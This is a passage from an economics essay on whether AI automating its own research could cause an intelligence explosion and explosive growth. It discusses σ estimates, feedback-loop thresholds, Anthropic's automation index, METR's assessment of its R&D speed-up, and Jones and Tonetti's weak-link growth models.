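Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries during those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be good substitutes. In the baseline estimate, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.6 per cent rise in compute per employee, so σ is about 2.6.

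The alternative estimate assumes that researchers need experiments almost as large as the leading models of the day. It therefore uses the number of large experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute used to train a leading model. Computing got cheaper, but leading models grew so fast that each large experiment became more expensive. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra thinking alone would add nothing.

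The choice between these assumptions matters greatly for whether software progress alone could cause an explosion while the number of chips stays fixed. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run about 1 per cent more machine researchers. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate when $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than 1, where $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are the exponents in the idea production function. If σ is below 1, $\phi$ alone has to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then have produced an explosion.

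The data are too weak to settle the question. They contain only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. The data are weakest on research compute, which the paper sets at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The paper says this could badly distort the alternative estimate, because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

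The baseline result isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.5 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. The difference may not matter in practice for some time, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 still gives a sevenfold gain from a hundredfold increase in labour. The gain can't exceed about 270-fold, however much labour is added. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-authored, calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

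### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research effort has risen as models improved. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster with no further growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Leaving aside the extra chips and data that a successful company can buy, the condition is

$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

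- $r$ is the return to research, the eventual percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort.
- $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.
- $c$ is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold.

They set $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch AI's data, $c$ is about 6.5, so $u$ must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. In other words, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and those points must make the models useful enough to double research effort.

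The available evidence suggests that $u$ is lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive, though the survey concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it can only be loosely matched to the 16-point gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, so the loop's strength, $r \times u \times c$, is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

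A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Each gain leads to a smaller one, and the gains add up. In the model, staff and experimental chips would produce some growth on their own, and a loop of strength $p$ eventually multiplies that growth by $1/(1-p)$.

| Assumption | Research effort per index point | Loop strength | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain applies to a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
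| Fourfold gain applies to all research effort | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Threshold | 15% | 1 | No limit |

The first row probably interprets the survey better, because making people more productive doesn't give them more chips. But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate in the paper suggests, $r$ would rise to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The loop in the second row would then already be self-sustaining.

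The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models seem to add more per point than earlier ones. In a comparison by Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. From evidence like this, Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to keep strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

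They also describe ways in which it could stall. In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. In the single run reported, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding more, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed.

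Better algorithms may also need more training compute before they help much. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If this gap is inherent to the algorithms, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon gain little from new ideas. But the gap may exist because researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that suit large models. With a fixed supply, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small models.

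### How Anthropic measures automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26 per cent of the work was at AL4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

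IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude models therefore did the work, described it and graded it. If the grader overrates Claude's part, the 26 per cent figure is too high, but the rise from under 1 per cent is too large for a constant bias to explain.

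The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26 per cent took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. In practice the remaining work is faster too, because AI helps with most of it, but people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company called this a case of Amdahl's law.

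Other figures from the company are even harder to interpret. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* takes several from the documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September, and each engineer was adding over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Since April, the company's internal Claude use, priced at what customers pay, has been worth more each month than its staff costs (excluding shares). These figures show a huge increase in machine labour, but they don't measure how much of the code was useful for research, and the usage includes sales and operations.

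Surveys of staff are weak evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised the survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its framing, small sample and coarse questions. The group had earlier found that people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic's own estimate of its overall pace was more cautious than the staff surveys. In August it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR used numbers from that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators.

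### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They estimate that Anthropic now improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they think the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

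The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

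METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It also found no convincing evidence that a shortage of training compute, experimental compute, data or new algorithms would slow progress within 12 months. This counts against the version of Whitfill and Wu's model in which the need for large experiments limits progress, at least for a company whose supply of chips is still growing. But METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion about them.

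Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help rivals speed up too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to tell how much AI is speeding up research. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it received free use of Claude for the work.

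### Whether the doubling will compound

Before the METR report, the sceptical case was strong. Writers such as Ramez Naam saw no intelligence explosion in the public results. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times. By Amdahl's law, this implies that engineering took about a third of the time. In May, Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

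The new report weakens the claim that nothing has changed, at least at Anthropic. A more modest sceptic can still accept that progress is faster but doubt that it will keep accelerating. A loop that isn't self-sustaining can double the speed of progress, as the 2.3-fold speed-up in the table shows. According to METR, models also can't yet independently make major contributions to the most important parts of training. And Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so nobody has seen how the loop behaves when outside inputs stay constant.

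thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the opposite view. The post says that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. It points out that people who looked only at released models could mistake the acceleration for a single jump when Mythos appeared. It also notes that published estimates for Anthropic have risen quickly, from at least 1.5 times in September to 1.9 in November. Part of that rise comes from adding unreleased models to the data, so it isn't a measurement of how fast the loop itself is strengthening.

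The latest staff survey could support either reading. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model is less than 4.5 index points ahead, a doubling would put $u$ above the 15 per cent threshold. But actual progress rose only twofold. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, 12 times the labour gives 1.8 times the research effort if σ is 0.5, and 5 times if σ is 2. The twofold gain is closer to the first result, so the survey, taken literally, suggests that compute is limiting research. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, and if the true productivity gain was only threefold, a σ of 2 would fit just as well.

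Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be confined to certain kinds of work. The index mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and much of the search for better algorithms is also easy to check. A model could improve its own training code ever faster without getting much better at work that is harder to check or has to be learned from scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities at easily checked tasks narrow, and think an acceleration in these is more likely in the near term than one in the broad abilities that most of the economy needs.

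## Why the slowest tasks may hold back economic growth

Faster AI research may not make the whole economy grow faster, because most of the economy's work is very different from research. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost after launch because cold weather had stiffened its rubber seals, called O-rings. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The accident partly inspired Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development. In that theory, the parts of a complicated process can't make up for one another, so the worst part, which economists now call a weak link, limits the whole.

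The history of computing suggests that the slowest tasks limit productivity. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which calculation to run. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without raising the long-run rate.

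*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of weak links, fits it to American data and uses it to simulate the future. Its co-author Charles Jones is the economist behind the idea production function. Version 0.4 of the paper, dated 29 March 2026, warns that its numbers may change, and Jones presented slightly different simulations in May.

### Slow people and fast machines

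The model combines many tasks into output using the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 0.3, so every task is essential. Within each task, though, people and machines are perfect substitutes. Firms use whichever is cheaper, and automation is the switch from people to machines.

Automation saves money over time because machines improve faster than people. The switch itself saves nothing, because it happens when a machine and a person cost the same. Suppose a task costs $100 either way on the day a firm automates it, and wages and machine prices then stay the same. If machines improve by 4.1 per cent a year and people by 0.5 per cent, after 20 years a machine does the task for about $45 and a person for about $90.

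Jones and Tonetti use this to divide up past growth in productivity, meaning growth in output that extra labour and equipment don't explain:

$$g = b + s_K(m-h)$$

Here $m$ and $h$ are the yearly rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks, and $s_K$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines and other capital. The baseline $b$ is $h$ plus any growth from other sources. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are

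$$1.2 \approx -0.1 + 0.35\times 3.6.$$

So nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people. The baseline is low partly because the data exclude gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays much better today than in 1950.

They then calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the existing machines had kept improving, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

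These results rest on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given date. Its estimates for private business rise from 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the estimate of the machines' lead over people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

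The estimate also depends on σ. Stopping automation in 1950 would have removed at least 57 per cent of growth if σ is 0.1, and 134 per cent if σ is 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. I trust the direction of these results more than the percentages.

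### Unlimited software

Suppose AI made software free and unlimited tomorrow. The calculation is easiest with σ at 0.5, where the formula reduces to

$$\frac{1}{Y} = \frac{a}{S} + \frac{c}{E}.$$

$Y$ is total output, $S$ is the output of software tasks, $E$ is the output of everything else, and $a$ and $c$ are fixed weights. Software's share of spending, about 2 per cent, equals the software term's share of $1/Y$. If $S$ becomes infinite, that term disappears and $1/Y$ falls by 2 per cent, so output is multiplied by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2 per cent.

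For any σ below 1, the gain from an unlimited supply of tasks with a share $s$ of spending is

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

When σ is 0.5, this is the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law, with $s$ as a share of spending. With the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, the gain from software is even smaller, at 0.9 per cent.

The same formula applies to thinking. Labour receives about two thirds of income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, the kind a remote worker could do on a computer. Unlimited machine thinking would then raise output by 19 per cent.

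| Tasks in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive tasks, one third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 240% |
| Cognitive tasks, one half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The preferred value of σ has changed a good deal. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and found that unlimited thinking raised output by 50 per cent. In his summer essay, according to Conversable Economist, Jones puts cognitive labour at half of all inputs and gets a rise of 19 per cent, which implies a σ of 0.2.

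There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share would have risen. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the σ between tasks must be lower still.

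But this evidence comes from machines that could each do only a limited range of tasks. The software example likewise assumes that free software would do only what software does now. If AI wrote programs that took over accounting or delivery planning, those tasks would also become abundant and $s$ would be well above 2 per cent. So 2 per cent is a fair estimate of the value of cheaper software, but not an upper limit on the value of AI.

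### More code, fewer extra releases

The software industry already offers a small test of the weak-link idea. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but raised software releases by only 30 per cent.

Amdahl's law would fit these figures if writing code made up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Even if writing code took no time, releases would then rise by only 56 per cent. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing the code. Code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

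Comparing an early stage of production with a later one shows that much of the gain disappears, but not where or why. Some of the extra code may be padding, programmers may put more into each release, or the extra releases may arrive later. The 180 per cent is the top of a range, so my 36 per cent is only an illustration. A count of releases doesn't measure how useful the programs are, and results from one industry can't give a value of σ for the whole economy.

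The finding doesn't separate brain power from other limits either. Testing and review are mostly thinking, so better models could take over much of that work too, and this weak link may then disappear.

### Two simulated futures

The unlimited-software calculation leaves out new ideas. Jones and Tonetti's full model adds a feedback loop in which automation raises output, a constant share of output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve machines and make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. In the model, ideas get harder to find and population grows by 1 per cent a year.

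They simulate two versions. In one, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast, relative to people, as they did in American computer and electronics manufacturing between 1987 and 2017.

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
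| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income only means that the equations break down, since the model leaves out land and energy, which could run out. The dates in the fast version also need care because its growth starts at twice the historical American average. That version is best read as describing the decades after such a change begins.

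In slides from May, Jones calls the fast version "Moore's Law everywhere" and shows somewhat faster growth, starting at 4.7 per cent a year. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who disagrees with Jones, puts growth in that simulation at 13 per cent by 2040.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve, and almost all income goes to the people who do those tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow version, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures which was coming.

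If people always keep a dwindling share of the tasks, growth can explode only if the strength of the feedback loop also exceeds 1. The strength is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. In January, with σ at 0.5, it was 1.40 in the slow version, so growth did explode eventually. Yet income in 2060 was only 19 per cent above trend, compared with 13 per cent in March. The model's forecasts for the next few decades are therefore much steadier than those for the distant future, as long as AI follows past patterns.

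### If machines can do every task

In an ordinary economy, a firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less. If robots and AI can do all physical and mental work, including building more robots, the economy can produce labour the same way it produces equipment, and the shortage of people no longer limits growth.

The stock of machines then grows at the rate

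$$g_K = i\,\frac{Y}{K} - d,$$

where $i$ is the share of output that goes into new machines, $Y/K$ is the yearly output per unit of machinery, and $d$ is the rate at which machines wear out. Jones and Tonetti's values for the present economy are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05, which give 3 per cent a year. Full automation alone would therefore change little at first if nothing else changed. But if machines become four times as productive, the stock grows by 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.05, or 27 per cent a year. At the computer industry's rate of improvement this takes about 14 years, and at the rate for private business about 34. Output grows faster still, because the machines are improving as well as multiplying.

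Better ideas make this growth explosive. Doubling all the machines doubles output even with the same technology, but the larger economy can also pay for research that improves the technology, so output more than doubles. Kremer's model of population contains a similar feedback, in which more people produce more ideas, and the resulting technology supports more people.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already found in 2019 that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks could prevent this. Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion about explosive growth in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy.

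Economic growth might become explosive well before machines can do every task. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that help one another: better software speeds up hardware research, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, output approaches infinity within six years when software research is fully automated, along with only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

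### How soon the last tasks go

The dispute is largely about that condition. Jones and Tonetti estimate the speed of automation from past trends, and their critics think AI has already departed from those trends.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in the model a new idea improves machines at all automated tasks by the same proportion. Real inventors would target the bottlenecks, because scarce work is expensive and automating it is most profitable. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Better tools for searching and combining existing research might also make new ideas easier to find, which would change the exponents in the idea production function.

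The point about bottlenecks seems to me the strongest of these, but high rewards don't guarantee quick results. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. Driving is a huge and expensive human task, yet it has taken more than 20 years to get from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, run by an American defence agency, to today's self-driving cars.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of input. I doubt this alone would change much, because the model already treats machines as perfect substitutes for people in any task they can do. A digital worker is in effect another machine, and its impact depends on how many of the remaining tasks it can do.

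Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. The Bayesian Investor blogger predicts that machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires by about 2030, because robots will learn general skills instead of one job at a time. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, far outside both simulations, which Jones and Tonetti describe as two extremes.

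The same critic argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output. This is only partly right. If energy becomes the scarce input, it will limit output instead, and how much will depend on how easily the economy can replace energy with something else.

The economists' best reply is that growth stayed near 2 per cent through many earlier inventions that looked just as general. Jones considers the possibility that AI will only keep growth from slowing, as those inventions may have done, which would fit the evidence that the American economy needs ever more research to sustain the same growth. But no earlier machine could learn most office tasks from text. The data behind the model also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

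The two sides disagree more about when AI might speed up growth than about how. Jones accepts that growth could explode, "but slowly", and expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. A capable and affordable general-purpose robot would be much better evidence for the faster view than another improvement in programming, because it could do the tasks that the slower view expects to hold back growth.

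### What is scarce besides thought

The model can be used to test Bostrom's claim for the economy as a whole. In a competitive market, an input's share of income equals its control factor. Jones and Tonetti's division implies that cognitive labour, manual labour and capital each receive a third, so brain power would be no more limiting than the other two. In Jones's later essay, cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs, which would clearly make brain power the chief limit.

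Neither share was measured, and both would be hard to measure cleanly, because many jobs mix the two kinds of work. An electrician tracing a fault, for example, is paid for thinking and manual skill at the same time. Since Bostrom's term covers all human thinking, dividing jobs into cognitive and manual probably understates brain power's share. But a machine that could only think would still need someone to do the manual work.

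Brain power would also quickly become less important once it was abundant. If its share is one third and σ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in cognitive labour would raise output by almost 19 per cent, the most that extra cognitive labour alone could add. Its control factor would fall from 33 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. After that, even a thousandfold increase would add almost nothing unless the extra thinking led to ways round the other limits.

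Manual work is the most obvious thing that could hold back growth. Conversable Economist notes that land and natural resources could too, since AI can't create more of either. Energy could also become a limit sooner than it seems. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, it would double about every two and a half years. If energy use rose in step, within about 35 years humanity would need as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Better thinking could reduce the energy needed per unit of output, but is unlikely to keep up with that growth over several decades.

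Laws and organisations also cause delays. As with peer review, machine thinking could shorten delays caused by a shortage of experts. It could do less about the time people want for raising objections, or the time a regulator has to wait for clinical trial results. A firm may also take years to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electricity.

These figures all measure economic output, which isn't quite what Bostrom meant by the development of civilisation. The model also can't isolate the effect of brain power on invention, because it treats research as spending from general output and doesn't count researchers separately. Some gains barely show up in output. Conversable Economist suggests, for example, that several more decades of healthy life might matter more to people than faster growth.

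Some tasks may stay human because customers want a person to do them. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, so a faster robot wouldn't be a substitute. If such work always accounts for some of the economy's tasks, measured growth will eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at it. This would be an unusual bottleneck, because everything machines can make would by then be plentiful and people would be spending most of their money on work done by other people.
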